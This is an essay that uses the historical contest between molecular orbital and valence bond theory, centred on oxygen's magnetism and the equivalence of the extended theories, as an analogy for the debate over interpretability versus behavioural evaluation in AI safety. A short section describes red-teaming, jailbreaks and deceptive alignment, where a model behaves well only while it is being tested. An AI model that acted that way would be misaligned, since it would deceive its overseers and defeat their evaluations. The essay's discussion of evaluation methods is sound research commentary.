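# Molecular orbital and valence bond theory as a precedent for reconciling rival approaches in AI safety

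## The two theories of bonding and the two ways of examining an AI system

Molecular orbital (MO) theory and valence bond (VB) theory are the two main ways chemists use quantum mechanics to explain how atoms hold together in molecules. Physicists and chemists worked out both in the late 1920s and early 1930s. In VB theory, a molecule consists of atoms joined by shared pairs of electrons, while in MO theory the electrons can spread over the whole molecule. Supporters of the two theories competed for decades to win over working chemists. In the usual account, MO theory won because it explained the magnetism of oxygen, and theorists then showed that the two theories are the same when extended far enough.

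Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about how much two kinds of evidence are worth. Mechanistic interpretability studies what a neural network computes internally, while behavioural evaluation judges a system by its outputs on chosen inputs. If the chemical story is accurate, it suggests that the dispute should end once researchers find a case that decides between the two approaches, as oxygen is said to have done for the bonding theories, or prove that the approaches are equivalent. Nobody seems to have defended this comparison in print, so it has no standard version. Whether it holds depends first on what happened in chemistry.

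### Why chemists need approximations

Both theories approximate a molecule's wave function, which nobody can calculate exactly. The wave function is the mathematical object from which physicists compute everything measurable about the molecule's electrons. Its square, for a given arrangement of the electrons, gives the probability of finding them arranged that way. The wave function is the solution to Schrödinger's equation, which includes the attraction between electrons and nuclei and the repulsion among the electrons.

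The equation can be solved exactly when there is only one electron. Mulliken (1966) gave two examples in his Nobel lecture, *Spectroscopy, molecular orbitals, and chemical bonding*: the hydrogen atom, and the hydrogen molecule minus one of its electrons. Adding a second electron prevents this, because what each electron does depends on where the other is. Mulliken compared the situation with the solar system. The sun pulls on each planet much harder than the planets pull on one another, so an astronomer can work out each orbit separately and add small corrections afterwards. Electrons crowd together far more than planets do, and their repulsion is too strong to treat as a small correction. A water molecule has ten electrons, so its wave function depends on thirty position coordinates at once, and the problem can't be split exactly into ten problems of three coordinates each.

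Chemists usually break it up anyway, by treating each electron as moving under the attraction of the nuclei and the *average* repulsion of the other electrons. They solve for one electron at a time and repeat the process until the answers stop changing. Each answer is an orbital, a wave function for a single electron. An atomic orbital belongs to one atom, while a molecular orbital extends over a molecule. An orbital can hold at most two electrons, which must have opposite spins (spin is the property that makes each electron behave like a tiny magnet). Mulliken borrowed the physicist John Van Vleck's description of a set of orbitals as "a housing arrangement for electrons".

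The averaging misses how real electrons avoid one another from moment to moment, an effect chemists call electron correlation. Mulliken said that orbitals without it are good enough to account for the periodic table but "by no means exact". The two theories could look quite different and both be useful because each is a first guess at the same unknown wave function. Such a guess may work well for one purpose and badly for another.

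### Valence bond theory

The central idea of VB theory is older than quantum mechanics. Lewis (1916), in *The Atom and the Molecule*, proposed that an ordinary chemical bond is a pair of electrons shared by two atoms. Much of his evidence came from counting electrons. Among tens of thousands of known compounds, he could name only a handful with an odd number of outer electrons, and those were highly reactive. Lewis drew the pair as two dots between the symbols of the atoms, and chemists still do. He could not explain why two negative charges should pair up.

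Walter Heitler and Fritz London explained the bond in the hydrogen molecule, which has two nuclei and two electrons, in 1927. They put one electron near each nucleus. Because electrons are indistinguishable, the wave function must also include the arrangement with the electrons swapped. Mixing the two arrangements gives a lower energy than that of two separate atoms, so the atoms stay together. Shaik, Danovich and Hiberty (2021), in *Valence Bond Theory*, a history by advocates of the theory, attribute about 75% of the molecule's bonding to this mixing in Heitler and London's calculation and about 90% in modern ones.

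Linus Pauling was in Europe at the time to learn the new quantum mechanics. He recognised Lewis's electron pair in Heitler and London's result and began building a general theory from it, while the physicist John Slater did much of the same work independently. One obstacle was that carbon forms four equivalent bonds even though it has one outer atomic orbital of one kind and three of another. Pauling and Slater mixed the four orbitals into four identical hybrids that point to the corners of a tetrahedron, the shape chemists had long assigned to carbon's bonds.

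In VB theory, a bonding pattern is covalent when the bond's two electrons sit on different atoms and ionic when both sit on the same one. Pauling described the bond between unlike atoms as a mixture of these patterns. When no single drawing fit a molecule, he similarly mixed several drawings and called this resonance.

In his Nobel lecture, *Modern structural chemistry*, Pauling (1954) applied resonance to the amide group, which joins the units of a protein chain. The group can be drawn with a double bond between carbon and oxygen or between carbon and nitrogen, and Pauling estimated that the actual structure was a mixture of 60% the first and 40% the second. A carbon–nitrogen bond that is 40% double resists twisting, so the group's six atoms should lie in a plane. The measured length of that bond supported the estimate, and knowing that the group was flat helped researchers determine the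 structures of proteins. Pauling's reasoning started from drawings that any chemist could already read. Mulliken, the leading figure on the other side, conceded that the VB method at first appealed to chemists because it fitted their usual ways of thinking.

### Molecular orbital theory

MO theory came out of physics laboratories. In the early 1920s spectroscopists, who work out a molecule's energy states from the light it absorbs and emits, noticed that the excited states of two-atom molecules resembled those of single atoms. This suggested that electrons might move around the whole molecule much as they move around the nucleus of an atom. Robert Mulliken, a chemist by training who spent most of his career in physics departments, and the German physicist Friedrich Hund developed this idea. Niels Bohr had explained the periodic table by adding electrons one at a time to an atom's lowest free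 orbits, and Hund and Mulliken applied the same procedure to molecules. The chemist Inga Fischer-Hjalmars presented Mulliken's Nobel Prize in 1966. Her *Award ceremony speech* explains that the MO method begins with all the nuclei and electrons together, whereas earlier ideas began with complete atoms.

Hund and Mulliken first labelled each electron by the place it would have if someone squeezed the nuclei together into a single atom. Lennard-Jones (1929), in *The Electronic Structure of Some Diatomic Molecules*, objected that nobody can produce that condition, and that it matters more to know what happens when a molecule comes apart. He distinguished levels that bind the atoms from levels that push them apart, left the innermost electrons on their own nuclei, and placed the others one by one in the lowest levels available. This scheme implied that oxygen is magnetic. He also popularised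 writing a molecular orbital as a weighted sum of atomic ones, which remained the standard approximation for many years. He said his filling rules had to avoid conflict with what Heitler and London required, so in 1929 one of the founders of MO theory was still borrowing freely from what became the rival camp.

For hydrogen, MO theory puts both electrons into one orbital that covers the two nuclei equally, with each electron moving independently of the other. Two people who each choose one of two rooms by tossing a coin will end up in the same room half the time. Roughly speaking, the simplest MO description likewise has both electrons on the same atom half the time, while Heitler and London's description never does. Real electrons do sometimes share an atom, but less than half the time because they repel each other. Mulliken said the two methods lie "on opposite sides of an accurate description",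 and Pauling had already remarked in 1954 that the two treatments of hydrogen tend to become identical as they are refined.

Benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with a hydrogen on each, shows how differently the two theories can depict the same molecule. Six of its electrons do not belong to any one bond. Using valence bond theory, Pauling and his colleague George Wheland mixed five ways of pairing these electrons, and the two usual drawings of benzene, with alternating single and double bonds, contributed most to the mixture. Erich Hückel, a German physicist, put the same electrons into three molecular orbitals that run around the entire ring, and found that their energy was lower than that of three separate double bonds. Both calculations correctly predict that benzene is unusually stable.

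### Testing a model's behaviour and looking inside it

On the AI side, researchers study neural networks, above all the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. A network's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training sets. Its activations are the numbers it computes with those weights each time it receives an input. Developers design the training procedure but do not choose the weights themselves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People therefore have to investigate a finished model to find out whether it is safe.

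Behavioural evaluators use black-box tools, which need only the model's inputs and outputs. One such tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke the system into doing something it should not. In an automated audit, one AI system tests another in many invented situations, and a grader checks the transcripts for signs of bad behaviour. In an influential example of red-teaming, Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for another and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies.

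Results of that kind can show that a model is unsafe more easily than they can show that it is safe. One bad reply proves that the model can give bad replies, but a thousand good ones show only that it behaved well on those inputs. How far this extends to the next input depends on how well the testers chose. The hard case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it is in training or being tested and would act differently elsewhere. Barez and colleagues hold that red-teaming and other standard behavioural measures are not robust against it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a related complaint about jailbreaks, the tricks users use to get round a model's safeguards. He says testers can discover that a jailbreak exists only by stumbling on it. He suggests that developers might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically if they could see well enough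 inside the model.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to get that view. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The paper reports that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers use features as the parts instead. A feature is a pattern across many neurons that stands for one concept. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. Features that work together to carry out a task make up a circuit. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher deletes or alters a feature and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis implies. Without this intervention,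 the researcher knows only that a pattern accompanies a behaviour, not whether the model uses it.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that had learned to add numbers the way one adds hours on a clock, starting again from zero after a fixed total. People do this by adding the numbers and subtracting the fixed total if the sum reaches it. The network instead turned the numbers into waves and combined them with trigonometry, and its performance fell when the researchers deleted those waves. Sharkey and colleagues cite the case as a sign that a model may match human answers by a method no human would think of. A behavioural test that recorded only right and wrong answers would not have distinguished the two methods.

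Safety researchers hope to do the same with a large model and a more worrying skill. Sharkey and colleagues want to monitor systems for internal signs of dangerous reasoning, edit the mechanisms responsible, and predict how a model will act in untested situations. Barez and colleagues note that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. They think it is still unclear whether the methods are good enough to catch the failures that behavioural tests miss. One problem they discuss is that features can change when researchers rerun the autoencoder from a different random start. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reports a sharpening debate among experts about whether the research is worth doing.

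The two camps overlap. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the study of inputs and outputs as a form of interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By that definition, an account of a model's internals must be judged partly by whether it predicts the outputs correctly.

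### The story as four claims

The usual telling runs several assertions together. Taken apart, there are four, and each has a possible counterpart in AI safety.

1. A surprising prediction decided the contest. Galbraith, Shaik and colleagues (2021), in *Valence Bond and Molecular Orbital*, quote current chemistry textbooks that use oxygen to show that MO theory is the better one. The AI counterpart would be an experiment in which one approach correctly foresees something about a model that the other gets wrong.
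2. The winner replaced the loser. Physics Today's *Robert Mulliken* has MO theory "eventually win out" over its competitor. In AI safety, one kind of evidence would become the accepted basis for calling a system safe and the other would fade from use.
3. Theorists later proved the two equivalent. The counterpart would be a demonstration that a complete account of a model's internals and a complete account of its behaviour have the same content.
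4. The proof reconciled the camps. Researchers in AI safety would, on seeing such a demonstration, stop arguing about which approach is right and use whichever was handier.

The advice for AI safety depends on which of these claims hold up. Someone who believes that a prediction settled the matter and that the losing theory disappeared would look for a decisive experiment in AI safety, then fund the winning approach. If they were instead persuaded by the theories' equivalence and the peace that supposedly followed, they would set theorists to work on a common mathematical framework and want both approaches sustained in the meantime.

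The claims are also hard to reconcile with each other. If the two theories are the same in their complete forms, no measurement on oxygen or anything else can favour one complete form over the other. Galbraith and colleagues argue that any failure of VB theory must therefore be a failure of MO theory too. At most, oxygen could have counted against a simplified version of VB theory, and it would then matter whether VB theorists were using that version. The dates are a problem as well. Galbraith and colleagues say that theorists have known of the equivalence since the 1930s, while Shaik and colleagues say that VB theory was dominant among chemists until the 1950s. If both are right, the "later" in the third claim is wrong, and most chemists changed sides some twenty years after theorists learned that the two theories were equivalent.

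## What the magnetism of oxygen did and did not decide

A magnet attracts oxygen, weakly when it is a gas and strongly enough to see when it is a liquid. Chemists call this paramagnetism. In oxygen it comes from two unpaired electrons whose spins point the same way, so their magnetic effects add up. A molecule with two such electrons is in a triplet state. If every spin is paired with an opposite one, the molecule is in a singlet state, and a magnet normally repels it slightly (diamagnetism). A theory of bonding therefore correctly predicts oxygen's magnetism if it gives the triplet as the ground state, the state of lowest energy.

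### What chemists already knew about oxygen

In *On the Diamagnetic conditions of Flame and Gases* (1847), the English physicist Michael Faraday described sending streams of different gases past the poles of an electromagnet. Oxygen bent towards the line joining the poles. When he surrounded the magnet with coal gas, the oxygen clung to that line so firmly that he compared it to iron filings. He still believed that oxygen was diamagnetic, only less so than the other gases. His experiments compared one gas with another, so they could not show whether the magnet attracted oxygen or only repelled it less than the surrounding gas.

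In November 1850, Faraday settled the question of whether oxygen is magnetic, using experiments described in *Experimental Researches in Electricity*. He sealed oxygen into glass bulbs at different pressures, hung them two at a time from a delicate balance, one on each side of an iron core, and switched on the magnet. In each pair, the denser oxygen moved towards the core and pushed the thinner oxygen away. If oxygen were diamagnetic, the denser sample would have moved away from the core. Nitrogen moved in neither direction. Faraday concluded that oxygen is "a truly magnetic body" and proposed the word *paramagnetic* for the class of substances that includes oxygen and iron.

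The triplet was also known before the theory said to have predicted it. In 1928 Mulliken explained the dark bands that oxygen in the air leaves in the spectrum of sunlight as jumps from a triplet ground state to a higher singlet state. Each rotational level of the ground state was split into three, two of them very close together, as expected for a triplet. When Lennard-Jones submitted his paper on two-atom molecules in September 1929, he took oxygen's triplet ground state as given.

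### Filling the orbitals

An oxygen atom has six outer, or valence, electrons, so the molecule has twelve. Each atom's six occupy one round orbital, called 2s, and three dumbbell-shaped ones at right angles to each other, called 2p. When an orbital on one atom overlaps with its counterpart on the other, MO theory replaces the two with a bonding orbital and a higher-energy antibonding orbital. These correspond to Lennard-Jones's binding and repelling levels.

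Orbitals that lie along the line between the nuclei are labelled σ, and those that lie on either side of it are labelled π. An asterisk marks the antibonding ones. There are two directions at right angles to the line, and nothing in the molecule distinguishes them, so π orbitals come in pairs of equal energy. The online textbook page LibreTexts' *Molecular Orbital Theory Predicts that Molecular Oxygen is Paramagnetic* fills the orbitals from the bottom up like this:

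| Orbitals | Electrons | Effect on the bond |
|---|---|---|
| σ from 2s | 2 | strengthens |
| σ* from 2s | 2 | weakens |
| σ from 2p | 2 | strengthens |
| two π from 2p | 4 | strengthens |
| two π* from 2p | 2 | weakens |

The last two electrons have two orbitals of equal energy available. They could share one, with opposite spins, or occupy one each. Hund had found that electrons in the same situation in atoms occupy separate orbitals with parallel spins. Electrons with parallel spins stay further apart, which lowers their repulsion energy. The ground state of oxygen is therefore a triplet.

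The same count gives the strength of the bond and the size of the magnetism. Eight electrons strengthen the bond and four weaken it, so the bond order is (8 − 4)/2 = 2, a double bond. If only spin contributes, a molecule with *n* unpaired electrons has a magnetic moment of √(*n*(*n* + 2)) Bohr magnetons, the standard unit at this scale. This is √8, or about 2.83, for *n* = 2, and zero for a singlet.

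Lennard-Jones reasoned similarly in 1929, writing that when two electrons are in different molecular levels, the state with the most parallel spins is lowest in energy, "as is the case in atoms". He concluded that the oxygen molecule and the boron molecule, B₂, should both be paramagnetic. Nitrogen has two fewer electrons than oxygen, so its π* orbitals are empty and it should be diamagnetic.

### Pairing the electrons

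In VB theory, each oxygen atom brings two unpaired electrons to the bond. One electron from each atom pairs along the line between the nuclei, and the remaining two pair alongside it, which gives the double bond O=O of Lewis's dot structure. No electron is left unpaired, so the molecule should be a singlet and a magnet should not attract it.

In 1929 Lennard-Jones complained that Heitler and London's theory could not explain both why oxygen atoms bind and why the molecule is a triplet. Heitler and Pöschl (1934), in *Ground State of C2 and O2 and the Theory of Valency*, acknowledged that the theory "in its original form" makes the lowest state of a two-atom molecule a singlet. Experiment seemed to contradict this for both oxygen and C₂, while Hund, Mulliken and Lennard-Jones had reached the right result by a different method.

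By then Pauling had repaired the theory. *The nature of the chemical bond. II* (Pauling, 1931) introduced one-electron and three-electron bonds. It appeared in September 1931, two years after Lennard-Jones submitted his paper.

Pauling's picture and the O=O drawing share the σ bond and the electrons in the 2s orbitals. They differ in where they place the other six electrons, which occupy 2p orbitals in two planes at right angles to each other. The O=O drawing puts two of them in one plane, where they form an ordinary bond, and four in the other, two on each atom. These four can't form a bond, and they repel each other because electrons with the same spin can't occupy the same space.

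Pauling put three electrons in each plane instead. Within a plane, one atom has two electrons and the other has one. The reverse arrangement has the same energy, and mixing the two arrangements lowers the energy, much as it does in Heitler and London's treatment of the hydrogen molecule. The resulting three-electron bond leaves one electron unpaired in each plane. When the two unpaired spins are parallel, the molecule is a triplet.

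Whether this arrangement really has the lower energy takes a short calculation. Hoffmann, Shaik and Hiberty (2003), in *A Conversation on VB vs MO Theory*, argue over how hard it is, and Shaik insists that it fits on the back of an envelope. It needs two quantities. One is the overlap *S* between neighbouring orbitals, which lies between 0 and 1. The other is β, a negative energy that measures how much electrons gain from spreading between the two atoms. In the usual rough approximation, the energies relative to orbitals that don't interact are:

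- one ordinary bond and one four-electron repulsion: 2β*S*/(1 + *S*²) − 4β*S*/(1 − *S*²)
- two three-electron bonds: 2β(1 − 3*S*)/(1 − *S*²)

With *S* = 0.15, which is about right for these orbitals in oxygen, the ordinary bond lowers the energy by 0.29 units of |β|, but the repulsion raises it by 0.61, so the energy of the O=O arrangement rises by 0.32 overall. The two three-electron bonds together lower the energy by 1.13. The estimate exaggerates the gap because it leaves ionic structures out of the ordinary bond, but it puts the arrangements in the right order. It does not show that the two unpaired spins are parallel. For that, VB theory needs Hund's principle about electron repulsion, just as MO theory does.

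The two pictures are closer than they look. In the MO scheme, too, each plane holds three π electrons, two in a bonding orbital and one in an antibonding orbital, which makes half a bond. Together, the two half-bonds and the σ bond give a bond order of two.

Heitler and Pöschl also obtained the triplet from VB principles. Pauling taught the three-electron bonds in his popular undergraduate textbook, and Wheland included them in his book on resonance. But Lennard-Jones made his complaint in 1929, and no VB theorist seems to have published the three-electron bonds before 1931. Shaik, Danovich and Hiberty therefore go too far in *Valence Bond Theory* when they say that the theory "always" described oxygen this way, and so see no obvious reason for his complaint.

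### Whether it was a prediction

Faraday had established that oxygen is paramagnetic 79 years before Lennard-Jones derived it from MO theory, though accounts such as the LibreTexts page typically say that the theory "predicts" it. Whether the order matters depends on why we should value predictions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the early form of the distinction. A consequence of a theory is a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if somebody had. Many philosophers think predictions support a theory more strongly. Patrick Maher argued for this with an example in which one person watches 99 coin tosses, records the results, and guesses that the hundredth will be heads. Another person names all hundred results in advance and is right about the first 99. Their lists are identical,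 but most people would trust the second person's hundredth result more, because somebody who can predict 99 tosses correctly probably has a reliable method.

Others have doubted that it matters at all whether a hypothesis came before the evidence. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that a hypothesis proposed before the evidence usually has other grounds, and that people credit the prediction with support that these grounds provide.

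Einstein's account of Mercury suggests that how a theory comes to explain a fact is a better test than whether the fact was already known. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit slowly turns in a way Newton's theory could not easily explain. Einstein did not use this fact to build general relativity, and Elie Zahar counted it as novel for that reason. Worrall likewise holds that a known fact can strongly support a theory if the theory explains it without assumptions tailored to that fact. For instance, the planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards in the sky, and in Copernicus's system this simply follows from the Earth overtaking other planets or being overtaken by them.

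MO theory does well on this test. Hund's rule came from atoms, and the two π* orbitals have equal energy because of the molecule's shape. Some doubt remains because Hund adjusted his order of levels to fit known facts, and Mulliken was studying oxygen's spectrum while he worked out where its electrons go. But the result for oxygen hardly depends on the adjustable part. If the bonding σ and π levels from 2p switch order, the first ten valence electrons still fill everything below the π* pair. Lennard-Jones's claim about B₂ may have been a prediction even in the strict sense, if nobody had yet measured that molecule, but it did not make the theory famous.

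Alan Musgrave proposed counting a fact as novel for a theory if the best available rival does not imply it, a standard that suits a contest between two theories. By this standard, oxygen's magnetism favoured MO theory from September 1929, when Lennard-Jones submitted his paper, until September 1931, when Pauling published his. After that, both theories gave the right answer.

These two years came near the start of the contest, and VB theory then dominated chemistry until the 1950s, so it is hard to see how oxygen could have decided the matter in MO theory's favour. The mistaken belief that VB theory fails on oxygen may have helped MO theory later. Shaik recalls that in his student days chemists regarded VB theory as flawed or simply dead, and a generation taught this had less reason to reconsider the theory. Any such effect would have come from the story about the experiment, because the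 experiment itself no longer gave a reason to prefer either theory.

### Why a wrong answer did not refute the theory

Some wrong answers refute a theory, and VB theory had a wrong answer in 1929. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained in *Physical Theory and Experiment* why wrong answers refute theories less often than people suppose. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist has to combine it with many other assumptions. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is false, but the experiment does not show which.

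Duhem's main example was an experiment on light. Newton had taken light to consist of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In the nineteenth century, Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. Many physicists thought this proved that light is not made of projectiles. Duhem replied that the result refuted only Newton's system as a whole, which also included assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles. He said physicists could have built another projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who must work out what is wrong with a patient from the symptoms, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

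The failed VB prediction for oxygen also rested on the assumptions that atoms bond because their electrons mix between alternative arrangements, that electrons form pairs wherever they can, and that filled orbitals facing each other raise the energy too little to matter. Pauling kept the first assumption and gave up the others.

A repair of this kind is suspect if it is ad hoc, which for Karl Popper meant that it was introduced to explain one particular difficulty and could not be tested on anything else. The three-electron bond is not ad hoc in this sense, because Pauling proposed it as a general type of bond, alongside the one-electron bond he used for the hydrogen molecule that has lost an electron.

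Sometimes the evidence against a theory is wrong. Heitler and Pöschl listed C₂ beside oxygen as a molecule whose ground state seemed to contradict the original VB theory. Spectroscopists later found that the ground state of C₂ is a singlet, so a chemist who had treated C₂ as the deciding case in 1934 would have rejected VB theory for a correct prediction.

Duhem had another objection to crucial experiments, which are meant to establish one of two theories by eliminating the other. Eliminating one theory establishes the other only if there is no third possibility, and a physicist can never be sure of having listed every possibility. In the oxygen case, the third possibility was a better version of valence bond theory, the theory that had just failed.

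### The textbook contest and Hoffmann's reply

Galbraith and colleagues quote a textbook that says the simple valence bond (VB) picture "can't be right" because it makes oxygen's electrons spin-paired. They trace the mistake to a belief that VB theory is the same as Lewis's dot drawings. VB theory requires the arrangement of electrons with the lowest energy, even if it leaves electrons unpaired that could have paired.

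LibreTexts' *Dioxygen* is more careful. It correctly calls oxygen a classic example of a molecule that "a simple Lewis structure fails" to describe but an MO approach explains, and it makes no claim about VB theory.

Shaik and Hiberty (2003), in *Myth and reality in the attitude toward valence-bond (VB) theory*, describe the supposed failure on oxygen as a myth of unclear origin. They accept, however, that chemists got wrong answers for cyclobutadiene, a ring of four carbon atoms, from an oversimplified form of the theory. Hiberty and Braida (2018) attribute the charge about oxygen to "simplistic reasoning". All three advocate VB theory, but the papers of 1931 and 1934 support their account. The myth may have started with Lennard-Jones's remark of 1929, which was fair when he made it but which textbook authors could have gone on repeating without checking what Pauling did next.

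The textbook comparison sets a good version of MO theory against a poor version of VB theory. It gives MO theory the right set of orbitals and Hund's rule, but represents VB theory with a drawing and no calculation of energies. It would be just as easy to choose a comparison that unfairly favors VB theory. The simplest MO description of hydrogen still puts both electrons on one atom half the time when the atoms are far apart, which is badly wrong, yet no textbook concludes that MO theory fails on hydrogen. A comparison of AI methods can go wrong in the same way if researchers tune one method carefully and run the other in its crudest form.

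Roald Hoffmann, who is best known for using MO theory to work out which chemical reactions can happen, gave the best answer to this in his conversation with Shaik and Hiberty. He first listed oxygen among VB theory's failures. When the other two pressed him, he agreed that he should not have called them failures. But he said that nobody had obtained these results from VB theory, even though it could have produced them. People want theories that make predictions, preferably risky ones, and that anyone can use.

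Hoffmann is only partly right about oxygen. VB theory did explain its magnetism in 1931, but MO theory had done so first. Pauling did not help the VB side. He cited Lennard-Jones's paper for its notation without mentioning that it had already explained oxygen's magnetism, as Shaik concedes in the same conversation.

Hoffmann's point about ease of use is stronger. A four-mark question in a first-year examination at the University of Sydney (2004) required students to count oxygen's valence electrons, draw them as arrows in an orbital diagram, work out the bond order and say whether the molecule is paramagnetic. A student who follows the filling rules will arrive at two unpaired electrons without already knowing the answer. The VB calculation is also short, but the student must first suspect that the obvious drawing is wrong and think of an alternative to compare it with. Shaik replied that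 MO theory seems simple only because two generations of textbooks and good teachers have made it so. Textbooks and teachers have surely helped, but the VB calculation still needs the extra step.

Hoffmann also challenged the other two to name something important that VB theory had predicted, or explained more neatly, in the previous sixty years. Shaik offered another case of magnetism. A VB model had led him and others to clusters of lithium atoms in which all the outer electrons have parallel spins. The binding in these clusters can reach 12 kilocalories per mole for each atom, even though they contain no electron pairs and so, by Lewis's rule, should not hold together.

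## How the two bonding theories become the same when extended

Pauling's three-electron bonds and Lennard-Jones's filled orbitals both give oxygen two unpaired electrons, and this agreement is part of a more general result. Each theory starts from a rough wave function and has a standard way of improving it. VB theorists mix in more structures, including ionic ones, while MO theorists mix in more ways of filling the orbitals, a method called configuration interaction. Once both have added every structure or filling their orbitals allow, they have the same wave function. Slater and Van Vleck pointed this out in the 1930s, and for hydrogen it can be proved with ordinary algebra.

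### Multiplying out the hydrogen functions

Let *a* be the lowest atomic orbital of one hydrogen atom and *b* that of the other. In the arrangement *ab*, electron 1 is in *a* and electron 2 is in *b*, and *ba* is the reverse. In *aa* both electrons are on the first atom, and in *bb* both are on the second. The two spins are opposite, which multiplies every term by the same factor, so we can leave spin out of the algebra.

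Heitler and London's function is *ab* + *ba*, which is purely covalent. In simple MO theory both electrons occupy the bonding orbital, *a* + *b*. Each moves independently of the other, so the function for the pair is the product of the two one-electron functions:

(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*) = (*ab* + *ba*) + (*aa* + *bb*)

The first bracket on the right is Heitler and London's function. The second is ionic and has the same coefficient, so the simple MO function is half covalent and half ionic.

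Weinbaum's doctoral thesis, *The Normal State of the Hydrogen Molecule* (1933), addressed a problem Pauling had suggested to him. Weinbaum saw no reason to assume equal shares, so he let the proportion vary in the function λ(*ab* + *ba*) + μ(*aa* + *bb*). No trial function can have an average energy below the true lowest energy, so the best proportion is the one that gives the lowest energy. Weinbaum found that this happens when λ is 3.9 times as large as μ.

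An MO theorist can adjust the proportion too, by adding a second configuration with both electrons in the antibonding orbital, *a* − *b*:

(*a* − *b*)(*a* − *b*) = −(*ab* + *ba*) + (*aa* + *bb*)

The covalent part has changed sign and the ionic part has not. If *a* and *b* hardly overlap, each product needs a factor of ½ to keep the total probability at one. Mixing the first configuration with coefficient *c*₁ and the second with coefficient *c*₂ then gives:

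½(*c*₁ − *c*₂)(*ab* + *ba*) + ½(*c*₁ + *c*₂)(*aa* + *bb*)

Graves, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2023), in *The Electronic Structure of the Hydrogen Molecule*, derive this expression and note that a VB treatment gives the same result. Setting *c*₁ = λ + μ and *c*₂ = μ − λ reproduces any VB function with coefficients λ and μ. Every extended MO function is therefore an extended VB function, and vice versa. The arrangements with one electron in each molecular orbital also match. They are *aa* − *bb* for opposite spins and *ab* − *ba* for parallel spins.

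The orbitals in a real hydrogen molecule overlap substantially. In Weinbaum's best function, the overlap *S* is about 0.67, where identical orbitals would have an *S* of 1. The factor of ½ then becomes 1/(2 + 2*S*) for the first configuration and 1/(2 − 2*S*) for the second, but the conversion still works in both directions. In MO terms, Weinbaum's function has a *c*₂ of about −0.12 times *c*₁. Each configuration's weight is proportional to the square of its coefficient, so the simple MO configuration makes up almost 99% of the function.

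A function can be 99% simple MO even when its covalent coefficient is nearly four times its ionic one, because *a* and *b* overlap so much that the covalent and ionic functions are themselves very similar (their overlap is about 0.93). At the normal bond length, the excess ionic character in simple MO theory is therefore a smaller error than "half ionic" suggests.

### Pulling the atoms apart

The excess causes a much larger error when the atoms separate, because the simple MO function still puts both electrons on the same atom half the time. Lecture notes from Tel Aviv University give the calculation. Removing an electron from a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 electronvolts (eV), and attaching it to another releases only 0.75 eV, so the pair of ions lies about 13 eV above the neutral atoms. With half its weight on ions, the simple MO function puts the energy of the separated atoms more than 6 eV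 too high, an error larger than the bond energy of 4.75 eV. Graves and colleagues use the usual name for this error, the dissociation catastrophe.

The second configuration corrects it because when *c*₂ = −*c*₁, the ionic coefficient ½(*c*₁ + *c*₂) is zero and only Heitler and London's function remains. The best ratio *c*₂/*c*₁ changes from about −0.12 at the normal bond length to −1 at complete separation. In VB terms, this same change means that the ionic coefficient μ falls to zero.

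Both simple theories fail for fluorine, F₂, even at its normal bond length. According to the Tel Aviv notes, even the best single MO configuration gives the molecule a negative binding energy, which means it should fall apart. The simple VB function also fails to produce a bond, because the covalent structure on its own is repulsive. *Valence Bond Theory* attributes all the bond energy to the mixing of covalent and ionic structures, an effect Pauling had assumed to be negligible between identical atoms.

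### How much binding each treatment gives

Theorists have compared the treatments using hydrogen's binding energy, the energy needed to separate the molecule into atoms. In the figures below, the one for the extended theories is Weinbaum's, and the rest come from the Tel Aviv notes. Approximate wave functions overestimate the molecule's energy and so underestimate its binding energy.

| Treatment of hydrogen | Binding energy (eV) |
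|---|---|
| Simplest MO function, orbitals as in a free atom | 2.65 |
| Simplest MO function, size of orbitals adjusted | 3.49 |
| Best possible single MO configuration | 3.63 |
| Simplest VB function, orbitals as in a free atom | 3.20 |
| Simplest VB function, size of orbitals adjusted | 3.78 |
| Either theory extended, size of orbitals adjusted | 4.00 |
| James and Coolidge's function of 1933 | 4.72 |
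| Experiment | 4.75 |

The simplest VB function does better than the simplest MO function, and with adjusted orbitals it beats even the best single MO configuration. Weinbaum obtained 4.00 by combining covalent and ionic structures. Two MO configurations that use the same orbitals must algebraically give the same figure.

The extended theories still miss the experimental value by 0.75 eV, because both use only one orbital on each atom. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that either is accurate. Hubert James and Albert Coolidge recovered nearly all the missing energy with a thirteen-term function that belongs to neither theory and includes the distance between the two electrons. *The Physical Origin of Covalent Bonding* (2014) puts their result within 0.6 kilocalories per mole (about 0.03 eV) of the correct value.

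### Larger molecules and the conditions for equivalence

The same reasoning works for any molecule. Molecular orbitals are weighted sums of atomic orbitals, and a full set contains as many molecular orbitals as atomic ones, so a chemist can also write the atomic orbitals as sums of the molecular ones. Multiplying out any filling of the molecular orbitals gives a sum of VB structures, and multiplying out any VB structure gives a sum of fillings. The complete lists of fillings and structures therefore allow the same wave functions, meaning that they span the same space.

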